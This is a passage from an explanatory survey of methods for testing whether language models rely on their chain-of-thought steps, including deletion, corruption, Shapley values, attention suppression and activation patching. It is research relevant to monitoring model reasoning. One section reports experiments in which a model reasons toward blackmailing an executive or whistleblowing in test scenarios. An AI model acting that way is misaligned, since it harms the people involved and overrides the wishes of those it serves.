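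The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" has very little effect on the decision, because the earlier text has already settled it. A simple correlation would have made the sentence look important, since 99% of traces containing it end in rejection.

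## Deleting, corrupting and replacing steps

In resampling, the model writes the replacement for a step. An experimenter can instead edit the trace directly, by cutting it short, deleting a sentence, altering a number or rewording a passage, and then check whether the answer changes. These edits take far less compute than resampling, and most work on models that researchers can reach only through a paid API. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested sixteen models on up to six tasks for under $150.

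The results are hard to interpret because a model that gives the same answer after an edit may have ignored the edited step, repaired it, or found the same information elsewhere.

| Edit | Example from the pens trace | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncate | Stop after step 3 and ask for the answer | The model needed some of the missing text | The model could already answer at that point |
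| Delete | Remove step 5 and keep the rest | The model used step 5, or the gap confused it | Step 5 did nothing, or something else supplied its content |
| Corrupt | Change £8 to £9 in step 3 | The error probably reached the answer | The model repaired the error or never relied on the figure |
| Paraphrase | Reword steps 1 to 3 | The exact wording mattered, or the rewording lost something | The wording carried nothing beyond its meaning |
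| Replace | Put "..." or a different sentence in place of step 4 | The original mattered, or the new text had an effect of its own | The model didn't need the original |

For every edit except truncation, the experimenter must also choose whether to keep the later steps, which still contain £7.20, or have the model write new ones, which gives it a chance to correct the problem.

### The 2023 tests

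In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran most of these tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged only four sentences.

For the truncation test, the researchers cut each trace after every sentence in turn and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as it did with the full trace. They summarised the curve by the area above it, which is zero if the model gives its final answer from the start and larger if the answer keeps changing until late in the trace. For the corruption test, a language model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the chat model continued from there. Here are four of the eight sets.

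| Questions | Area, truncation | Area, added mistake | Accuracy gain from the trace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

On AQuA, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on the three sets with the smallest areas. Surprisingly, the model's answers depended on the trace more on LogiQA than on any other set except AQuA. The trace barely improved accuracy on LogiQA, so a model can evidently rely on text that doesn't help it.

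Two other tests checked whether a trace helps for reasons a reader can't see. The extra tokens might simply give the model more time to compute, so Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with strings of dots of various lengths, but accuracy didn't rise. The wording might also carry hidden information, so they had a language model that couldn't see the question reword the opening sentences, and the chat model continued from the new version. Accuracy stayed almost the same. They reworded only the opening because the last sentences of a trace nearly always state the answer, which would have made the result trivial, and the same precaution matters for deletion tests.

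Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, presumably because the larger model could answer more of the questions directly. They present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, but acknowledge that they cannot say how much weight each test deserves without independent knowledge of the model's internal reasoning.

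Later work has sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from these tests. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the dots test replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and counts the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. The prompts in that experiment contain a hint about the answer, which remains after the replacement. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model could reach it from the prompt without the trace. The trace could still accurately describe how the model used the prompt.

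### Shapley values and the voting problem

Another experiment showed why single edits can mislead. In *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, Gao (2023) took GSM8K problems that GPT-4 had solved, changed one number in the trace by up to 3, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5. On problems that GPT-4 could solve only by writing out its reasoning, it still did so 65% of the time, so an ability to answer without the trace doesn't explain the result.

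One explanation is that GPT-4 treated the wrong number as a typo and carried on with the number it expected, as people do when they read. Another is that the model had more than one source for the number. If it takes the most common value from three places in the text, changing any one of them has little effect, even though it uses all three.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this second possibility. Imagine adding the steps to an empty trace one at a time, in every possible order. A step's Shapley value is the average improvement when it joins:

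$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ steps, and $v(S)$ is the probability of the answer when only the steps in $S$ are present.

The redundant version of the pens trace has two derivations of £7.20, which we can treat as two steps. Suppose the model reaches £7.20 in 20% of runs with neither derivation and in every run with one or both. Deleting only one derivation doesn't change the probability of reaching £7.20, so a deletion test gives each a score of zero. When the derivations are added one at a time, the first raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.4.

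Gao applied the method to the numbers in an example trace, blanking them out with underscores. The attributions were more spread out in stronger models, with an entropy of 0.80 nats for text-davinci-001 (an early OpenAI model), 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4. One example is weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, editing one step at a time understates how much the strongest models use their traces.

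Computing Shapley values exactly is impractical for long traces, since a trace of 144 sentences has $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. *SalaMAnder* (2025) reduces the computation by treating each mathematical expression as one unit and sampling subsets of each size at random. A commenter on Gao's post objected that Shapley values let steps join in any order, when order matters to a language model. This doesn't rule out the method, because the steps in each subset can still appear in their original order. But many subsets, such as steps 2, 5 and 7 alone, are texts that the model would never write, and the average includes its outputs for all of them.

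*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It fits a linear equation that predicts the log probability of each part of the trace from the earlier parts, by default using deletions of one part at a time. In tests on four reasoning models, its scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of rival methods. However, a linear equation adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent cases where either of two steps is enough. The paper lists both the linear form and the single deletions among its limitations.

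### The claim that most reasoning is decorative

Basu and Chakraborty's study is the broadest use of deletion so far. They had each model answer questions step by step and used a program to split each response into sentences. They then gave the model the question and all but one of the sentences, and it answered again. Necessity is the share of deletions that changed the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that led to the original answer when the model was given only the question and that sentence. The combined score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency), is near 1 if every step is needed and no step is enough alone.

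| Model | Task | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Film review sentiment | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | Medical questions | 1.7% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GSM8K | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Film review sentiment | 37.1% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | GSM8K | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | Film review sentiment | 88.3% | 1.6% |

The Claude Opus figure comes from 486 medical questions. The model's responses averaged 5.8 steps, so about 50 of roughly 2,800 deletions changed the answer. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models produce "decorative" reasoning, text that looks like computation but contributes nothing to the answer. They make an exception for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

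A simpler explanation for the low scores is that the answer can remain in the text after a step is deleted. In the paper's own example of a medical response, the last step is "The most likely diagnosis is cholesterol embolization syndrome. Answer: B." Deleting step 3, about a blood test, leaves that diagnosis in place. The program drops sentences shorter than 15 characters, which would remove "Answer: B." but not the sentence naming the disease, and the methods section describes no other way of removing stated answers. In the pens trace, the equivalent test would delete step 4 and then ask for the price directly below "The answer is £7.20". The model also sees the question again, so it could work out the answer from scratch.

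Some of the high scores also look doubtful. A film review is either positive or negative, so even random guesses would match the original answer about half the time. When o4-mini was given the review with one sentence of reasoning, its answer matched only 1.6% of the time. Empty or unreadable replies would produce this pattern of high necessity and low sufficiency. Answer extraction did affect the results on a news classification task, where correcting the program that extracts the answers cut Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

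### Does it follow that the model didn't use the steps?

Basu and Chakraborty recognise that a model with several routes to the answer "would appear decorative" even if it genuinely reasons through them. They try to rule this out with a calculation. If a model has $k$ independent routes, each sufficient for the answer, deleting one step disrupts at most $1/k$ of them, so necessity should be at most $1/k$. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would then require at least 1,000 routes, which is implausibly many for judging a film review.

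The calculation has the inequality backwards. If necessity is at most $1/k$, then $k$ is at most 1,000, and two routes would satisfy that. Two complete routes with no shared step are enough to reduce necessity to zero, as in the redundant pens trace, so the low scores don't rule out redundancy.

Basu and Chakraborty's own data include cases that fit redundancy better than decoration. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 55 percentage points more accurate on GSM8K with a trace than without one, yet deleting a single step changed only 3.6% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and suggest that the structure of the text helps while its content doesn't. But Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from text without content, at least in the model they tested. A stated answer at the end of the trace would also explain just as well why deleting a step rarely changed the result.

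Another of their experiments used reviews written with either one cue or several conflicting cues, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Claude Opus's necessity rose from 3% with a single cue to 35% with conflicting cues, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 8% to 28%. Redundancy would produce this increase, because when a review contains only one cue, every sentence of the reasoning is likely to repeat it, so removing one sentence doesn't change the answer.

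Other deletion studies show that testing steps singly and jointly can give very different results. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), which tested four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500 (a subset of MATH), no more than 8.9% of steps were critical when deleted alone. For three of the four models, the share was lower on MATH-500, the harder set, probably because longer traces offer more ways to recover. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) measured how much of a trace must remain to support the answer when steps are deleted together. With ordinary prompts, this minimal core was 54% of the trace, rising from 42% on easy questions to 66% on hard ones. The two papers used different materials, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but it is clearly possible for over 90% of steps to be dispensable individually when only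 about half can be deleted together.

If removing any single step changes nothing, that shows at most that no step is indispensable when all the others are present. To show that the model doesn't use its steps, a researcher would need to remove every statement of the answer, delete steps in groups, and find that the model still gives the same answer. Comparing accuracy with and without the trace also helps. Basu and Chakraborty's case that the steps are decorative is strongest where they found that the trace didn't improve accuracy, as with Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2 on film reviews. Even there, the models might have used the trace to reach answers they could also have reached without it.

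### Normalised logit difference decay

Checking only whether the answer changes misses smaller effects. A corrupted step might reduce the model's confidence from 99% to 60% without changing its choice. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure confidence with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Their measure, normalised logit difference decay (NLDD), starts from the gap between the best correct token and the best incorrect one:

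$$LD = \frac{\max_{y\ \text{correct}} \ell(y) - \max_{y'\ \text{incorrect}} \ell(y')}{S}, \qquad NLDD = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100.$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit and $S$ is the typical spread of the model's logits, included to make different models more comparable. If the gap is 4 with the original trace and 1 after a corruption, the NLDD is 75. A negative value means the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer.

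Ye and colleagues corrupt a step with a small change, such as replacing "15 × 2 = 30" with "15 × 2 = 32", and cut off everything after it. They keep only corruptions that barely change the length and whose probability under the model isn't too low. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, on 100 examples each from GSM8K, a bracket-matching task called Dyck-n and a logic task called PrOntoQA.

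On GSM8K, corrupting the reasoning removed most of the models' confidence, with average scores of 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, however, Gemma got 99% of answers right and scored −52.5, so corrupting its reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer.

The paper's best-known claim is that traces have a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through, after which steps contribute little or do harm. It defines the horizon as the step, excluding the first, where corruption has the largest average effect. The positions it reports are less consistent than that range suggests.

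| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | Step 6 (75%) | Step 5 (63%) | Step 6 (75%) |
| Dyck-n | 12 | Step 11 (92%) | Step 11 (92%) | Step 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | Step 16 (100%) | Step 16 (100%) | Step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine fall between 70% and 85%, and in two cases the horizon is the last step. The definition also produces a horizon for any set of scores, because some step always has the largest average.

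The truncation also makes the scores hard to interpret. The corrupted trace ends at the corrupted step, while the clean trace runs to the end, so the score combines the effect of the error with the effect of losing everything after it. Ye and colleagues admit that a low score could mean either that the model didn't rely on the step or that the earlier steps were already enough. Earlier steps are most likely to be enough when the corrupted step comes late, so late steps might score lower even if the model normally reads them. The measure also uses only the first token of the answer, which is a problem for longer answers. If a corrupted step changed the answer from £7.20 to £7.40, both answers could begin with the same token and the measure would miss the change.

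### True Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues' True Thinking Score avoids some of these problems because it averages a step's effect with the earlier steps intact and its effect with their numbers altered. The alterations shift each number up or down by 1, 2 or 3, and the words "The final result is" prompt the model for its answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that altering step 6 of the pens trace lowers the model's confidence in £7.20 from 98% to 88% when steps 1 to 5 are intact, and from 80% to 20% when they are altered. The score is (0.10 + 0.60)/2 = 0.35. A deletion test with the rest of the trace in place would have measured an effect of only about 0.10.

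Most steps score far lower than this. In traces from a 7-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Some of the lowest-scoring steps were checks. In one trace, Nemotron3-Nano verified a trigonometric identity after deriving it, and scrambling the numbers in that check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion.

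Zhao and colleagues also removed low-scoring steps together, which gives stronger evidence than deleting steps one at a time. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly without the highest-scoring ones. They then trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average trace shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, although the paper describes the reduction as 66%.

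The pruning results show that the score is good at finding text a model can do without, but they are less conclusive about whether the model used that text when it was there. Later steps tend to have higher scores, so the half that survives pruning may include most statements of the result. If a sentence has no numbers to shift, the method deletes it instead. A plan such as step 4 therefore gets a different test from a sum such as step 6, and their scores aren't strictly comparable. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as a probe that may miss some causal routes.

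### Handwritten and resampled insertions

In all of these tests, the altered text comes from someone other than the model, or from the model in a different context. Macar and colleagues tested whether this matters, using the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might discourage the behaviour, such as ones expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative.

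The inserted sentences came from four sources. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models' traces, and sentences from other points in the same model's traces were all off-policy. For the on-policy edits, the researchers had the model write many possible next sentences at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the model went on to blackmail or expose someone. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some of them eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar whether the sentences were inserted at the most influential points in the trace or at random ones. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect from any source, so resampling doesn't automatically produce large effects.

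Macar and colleagues suggest that the model treats text it didn't generate as an error and corrects it. In one trace, the model had just written that only one executive could start the wipe. After the researchers inserted their own sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", the model went straight on to writing about the executive's keycard. A resampled sentence in a similar place, "However, that's speculative", referred to the specific idea before it, and the model then switched to a different plan.

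They also had the immediate effect of each insertion classified from the 128 characters on either side of it. This table shows how often the model carried on as before and how often it changed its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan | MATH: no effect | MATH: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
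| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones, even though they hardly affected the outcome. The model must often have changed course briefly and then returned to its original plan, which fits the idea of repair. But the experiment doesn't directly test whether the model detects that a sentence is foreign. Two results suggest that a sentence's relevance may matter more. Sentences from the model's own traces should resemble its usual writing, yet they had no more effect than handwritten ones. Insertions composed by an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities still had less effect than resampled sentences. A generic doubt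 may give the model less reason to change its plan than a doubt about what it has just proposed.

In the mathematics columns, handwritten sentences were ignored least often and resampled ones most often, which is a reason not to generalise too far. Macar and colleagues think a correction to a calculation depends less on context than a change of strategy does. Number edits on mathematics problems, which most of the corruption studies use, may therefore be less distorted than handwritten edits to a decision.

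### Choosing an edit and its controls

The best way to test whether a figure feeds into the answer is to replace it with one that would lead to a particular wrong answer. If step 3 of the pens trace is changed from £8 to £9, a model that follows the error should answer £8.10. That exact answer is much better evidence than any other change, because a model merely disrupted by the error would rarely produce it. The later steps should be deleted, since step 6 would otherwise still contain "10% off £8".

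A step that states a plan or a doubt has no number to corrupt, so it is better to replace it with a resampled step. Deletion is most useful for shortening traces, and a test for that purpose should delete all the unwanted steps at once, because the shortened trace will omit them all. Truncation shows the earliest point at which the model could give its answer, but it gives little evidence about which earlier step led to that answer.

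Several controls would have prevented the problems in these studies:

- Run the unedited trace again with the same settings, to see how often the answer changes by chance.
- Ask the question with no trace, to see what the model can do without one.
- Remove every statement of the answer from the text that remains.
- Paraphrase the same step, as Ye and colleagues did, to separate the effect of its content from the effect of any disturbance.
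- Make the same kind of edit at random positions.
- Read a sample of the raw replies, particularly if a score is far below what guessing would give.

The analysis is also worth repeating with a different division into steps. In the study of minimal cores, the core was 49% of the trace when the units were sentences and 67% when they were paragraphs, for the same model and questions.

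## Measuring influence from inside the model

If a model still answers £7.20 after someone alters step 3, the answer doesn't show whether the model ignored the step or repaired it. Researchers who have the model's weights can examine its computation between the altered step and the answer. They can also change the model's internal values without changing the text.

### Attention and activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. In the first layers, the activations encode little more than the token itself. By the middle layers, the activations at "£8" in step 3 of the pens trace might also encode that this is the price before any discount.

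Information passes between tokens through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and gathers information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. A step can therefore influence later text directly, when later tokens attend to it, or indirectly, when they attend to other text that the step led the model to write.

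### Receiver heads

A model computes attention weights whenever it runs, so checking which sentences receive the most attention is the method that needs the least extra computation. Bogdan and colleagues suspected that some attention heads would show this better than others. They searched the 1,920 heads of their main model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, as follows.

1. For each head, average the weights between tokens to get one weight for each pair of sentences.
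2. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from later sentences, counting only those at least four sentences away.
3. Measure how far a few sentences stand out from the rest, using a statistic called kurtosis.
4. Average each head's kurtosis over all the traces, and pick the heads with the highest values.

If $x_i$ is the attention that sentence $i$ receives and $\bar x$ is the average over $n$ sentences, the kurtosis is

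$$\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^4}{\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\big)^2}.$$

A head's kurtosis is about 18 if it attends strongly to one of 20 sentences and equally weakly to the others, but only 1 if it attends strongly to half of them and weakly to the other half. Bogdan and colleagues call heads with high kurtosis receiver heads.

Plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks got the most attention from these heads, and computations got little. This mostly matches the resampling results, except that self-checks had low counterfactual importance, so a check can evidently attract attention without changing the final answer.

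For individual sentences, receiver-head scores only weakly match average effects on later sentences under resampling. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.22, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They would rank two sentences from the same trace in the same order roughly 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so it is probably real, but it is too small for picking out individual steps.

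A sentence's position also affects its score. A sentence late in a trace competes with more earlier sentences for attention, which lowers its score, but it is also closer, on average, to the sentences that follow it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

They also tested whether receiver heads matter by switching heads off. Switching off 512 receiver heads cut accuracy on a set of MATH problems from 64.1% to 27.7%, while switching off 512 other heads, chosen to match layer by layer, cut it to 37.3%. With 256 heads off, the gap was only about four points, well within the margin of error. Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but the difference became clear only after the researchers disabled over a quarter of the model's heads.

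### Attention suppression

High attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence had an effect. Attention suppression tests for one by blocking the attention:

1. Run the model over the finished trace and record its predicted probabilities for every token.
2. Choose a sentence and stop all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head.
3. Run the model over the same text again.
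4. At each later token, calculate the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones.
5. Average the logarithms of these divergences over each later sentence.

This scores the link between the blocked sentence and each later sentence. Suppose we block step 3 of the pens trace, "At £2 a group, that is £8." The "£8" in step 6 should then be harder for the model to predict. Its predictions for step 7 should hardly change, because it can still copy £7.20 from step 6. Blocking therefore measures direct effects, whereas resampling measures total effects. Blocking also needs far less computation, because it takes one run per sentence and generates no new text.

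Bogdan and colleagues compared the suppression scores with the sentence-to-sentence scores from resampling. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces but averaged only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, which makes sense because an effect over a short distance is more likely to be direct. By the same rough conversion as before, the two methods would rank two links in the same order about 57% of the time overall and 62% of the time for the closer pairs.

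Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. That is a fair explanation for why the correlations aren't higher, but it doesn't show that either method is accurate. The correlations would also be low if suppression produced a lot of meaningless disturbance.

Blocking attention to a sentence may disturb the model, because it was never trained on text containing a sentence it can't attend to. Its predictions might change because it lacks the sentence's content, or because the gap puts it in an unfamiliar state. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation and checked the scores against resampling for this reason. Individual links can still look sensible. In the hexadecimal trace, for example, blocking the proposal to verify the 20-bit answer had a marked effect on the sentence that explains the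 error, which comes 54 sentences later.

A narrower form of blocking should cause less disturbance. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) first finds up to eight pivots, which are points where the model was unsure of the next token or where its predictions were shifting. At each pivot, the method blocks attention from that position to one earlier chunk of 16 tokens. It then measures whether blocking moves the predictions towards or away from the direction the trace took. In four small reasoning models, the top 5% of chunks accounted for about a quarter of the total influence.

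However, blocking one position leaves a lot of information in place. Tokens between the chunk and the pivot may already encode the chunk's content, and the pivot can still attend to them. Chang also leaves a direct comparison with resampling to future work, so it is unclear whether the highest-scoring chunks are the ones that change the answer.

### AttriCoT

Researchers can estimate similar links without access to attention or activations. AttriCoT, the linear method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, deletes parts of the prompt or trace and fits an equation of roughly this form for each step $t$:

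$$\log p(\text{step } t) \approx c_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,x_s + \sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,y_\tau.$$

Here $x_s$ is 1 if part $s$ of the prompt is present and 0 if it is missing, and $y_\tau$ is defined the same way for an earlier step $\tau$. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the influence scores, and $c_t$ is a constant. If deleting step 3 of the pens trace reduced the probability of step 6's exact wording from 0.5 to 0.05, then $\beta_{3,6}$ would be ln 10, or about 2.3.

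The main advantage of deleting steps is that it takes much less computation than resampling. Each deletion takes one forward pass, a single run of the model over existing text, which gives the new probabilities of all the later steps at once. The number of passes therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. For a trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, deleting each sentence once means processing about 600,000 tokens. Resampling the same trace means generating about 30 million tokens, which is also slower because the model has to produce them one after another.

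AttriCoT takes less compute than resampling because it never has the model generate a different continuation. It can therefore show that step 4 ("Wait, I should check whether the discount applies") makes step 5 more probable, but not that most rollouts without step 4 would have stopped at £8. It suits a first pass over a long trace, after which a researcher could resample from the few steps that look most influential.

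### Patching a stated step

Activation patching replaces a step's content, whereas blocking and deletion remove it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the usual form, which compares a clean run that gives the right answer with a corrupted run that doesn't. If copying one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the right answer, that activation carries information the answer depends on.

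Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane use patching to test whether a model relies on the steps it writes. They designed their task so that every patch has a known target. The prompt lists facts about made-up words and asks the model to follow a chain of between two and six of them. Here is an invented example:

- The keeper of Mupo is Tavel.
- The rival of Tavel is Sorn.
- The rival of Dakri is Winto.

When asked for the rival of the keeper of Mupo, the model writes "Tavel" as its first step and then answers "Sorn". In a second version of the prompt, the keeper of Mupo is Dakri, so the model writes "Dakri" instead. The researchers copy the activations at "Dakri" over those at "Tavel" in the original run. If the model relies on that step, it should answer "Winto", Dakri's rival, even though the written step is still "Tavel".

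Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count a step as load-bearing only if the model gives that exact answer, and they ran several controls. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and most of the patches were at layer 8 of 36.

| Test | What changes | Answers that switch to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Stated step | Activations where the model states the step | 76.9% |
| Random position | The same activations, put somewhere else | 11.3% |
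| Fact in the prompt | Activations of the fact behind the step, before any reasoning | 83% |
| After the answer | Activations changed once the answer has appeared | 0% |
| Unrelated word | Activations of a word from a different item | 1% to 15% |
| Text edit | The written word itself | 88.2% |

The model clearly relied on most of its stated steps. The result for facts in the prompt is a ceiling, because the answer has to depend on those facts. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane say the stated steps reach about 96% of that ceiling, although 76.9 divided by 83 is closer to 93%.

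Patches worked only in the early and middle layers. They had no effect by layer 20, presumably because the relevant information from the step had already moved to later tokens.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less than Qwen3-4B did. Patching switched its answer 54.8% of the time overall, and the rate fell from 68.4% for chains of two facts to 29.7% for chains of six. Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. The figures for Qwen3-1.7B cover only the 120 of its 250 attempts that gave a correct answer in the requested format.

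A known target also makes the results easier to interpret than those of other patching studies. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches every token along a trace, but reports that single-token effects are so noisy that they have to be averaged over groups of tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies activations from a reasoning trace into a run where the model must answer immediately. If the model then gets the right answer, the activations contained enough information to find it, but the model may not have used that information when it wrote the trace.

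### Why patching and text editing disagree

On the same items, text editing switched the answer more often than patching did. The gap was widest on the easiest items, at 20.2 percentage points for chains of two facts and 6.6 points for chains of six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its stated reasoning, and recommend treating text-editing scores as upper bounds.

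The gap could equally mean that patching understates the dependence. A text edit removes the original word completely, but a patch at layer 8 leaves "Tavel" in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. Patches also lose part of a word when the two words have different numbers of tokens. The researchers' ceiling supports this explanation. Changing the keeper of Mupo changes the correct answer, yet patching that fact failed to produce the new answer 17% of the time. Some of those failures may be ordinary mistakes by the model, but patching probably misses some real dependence, perhaps enough to account for the whole 11-point gap.

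The two tests also overlap. A patch at the first layer amounts to swapping the word, so it should give nearly the same result as an edit. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane chose layer 8 as their main layer partly to avoid this overlap.

Two small models from one family can't establish a trend with model size, and the task is unlike most reasoning. Each step is a single made-up word that the model needs for the next lookup, which leaves little room for redundancy. Ordinary traces also contain plans and doubts, and no alternative could replace a plan or doubt and lead to one predictable answer.

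### Interventions that change the mechanism

Both tests assume that the model handles an altered step in much the same way as the original. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that this assumption can fail. They had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers, using traces in a fixed format such as "213 + 300 = 513, 513 + 20 = 533, 533 + 4 = 537".

In their first experiment, they changed one digit in a step and checked the model's next result. If the second sum becomes "613 + 20", a model that relies on the text should write 633. The model followed the change only 39.3% of the time on average across the five kinds of step they tested. Even when it only had to copy the finished total, it gave the original answer about half the time.

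When the researchers let the model continue writing after a change, it usually corrected the error, even though the figures above, taken alone, suggest that much of the trace has little effect on the answer. In 60 continuations that they labelled by hand, the model explicitly corrected the mistake in 73.3% and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer by adding an odd extra step or by ignoring its own working.

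Kang and colleagues then tested whether the model changes where it attends when it encounters an altered digit. They recorded attention patterns from ordinary runs on other addition problems and forced the model to use those patterns while it processed the altered text. For the second sum, the results were:

| Attention | Model follows the altered digit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from runs with an altered digit | 14.7% |
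| Copied from ordinary runs | 73.3% |

The middle row is a control showing that copying attention patterns alone doesn't make the model follow the change. The last row suggests that the model relies on the written digit in ordinary runs, since it followed the altered digit even though any other route it normally uses to reach the answer would still have been available. In the free condition, the alteration apparently caused the model to attend elsewhere, so the test measured a different process from the intended one.

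This is the reverse of the result for the made-up words, where text editing gave the higher score and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treated it as an upper bound. For the second sum, text editing gave a score far below the model's apparent normal reliance on the step. Patching the middle layers made the model follow the change more often than editing the text did. Perhaps the error is easier to detect in the addition task because the correct 513 still appears just before the altered 613. In the lookup task, the model would have to search the list of facts again to find a conflict.

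The evidence comes from one simple task, and most of the other steps showed the pattern less strongly. But it does mean that a low score from an edit can have two explanations. Either the model didn't rely on the step, or it did but compensated for the edit. Editing is a fair test of what the model would do after making a mistake, because its ability to compensate is part of the answer. To find out what the model relied on in a particular run, you have to prevent the compensation, for example by freezing attention.

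Another way to measure a step's influence is to change the model's weights. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) briefly train a copy of the model to make one step less likely. They then give both models the text before that step and compare their confidence in the answer the original gives at that point. Because the text stops before the step, there is no altered step for the model to repair and there are no later steps to supply the missing content.

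When the researchers deleted steps from 50 correct traces, this score was generally better than attention or uncertainty at identifying steps the model could do without. However, each step needs its own round of training, and unlearning "10% off £8 is £7.20" might also damage the model's ability to calculate discounts in general. The researchers found that unlearning high-scoring steps reduced accuracy on unrelated problems no more than unlearning low-scoring ones, but that check wouldn't detect damage to closely related skills.

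### The commitment boundary

Many traces continue long after the model could have given its final answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, look for the point where that becomes possible. They cut a trace after each sentence, make the model answer, and record its confidence $p_i$ in whatever answer it gives. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

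$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

They also label each point in the trace. A confident answer that matches the final one is a final guess, a confident answer that differs is a mid-guess, and anything less confident is no guess. In the pens trace, £8 would probably be a mid-guess after steps 3 to 5. The boundary would probably be step 6, where £7.20 first appears.

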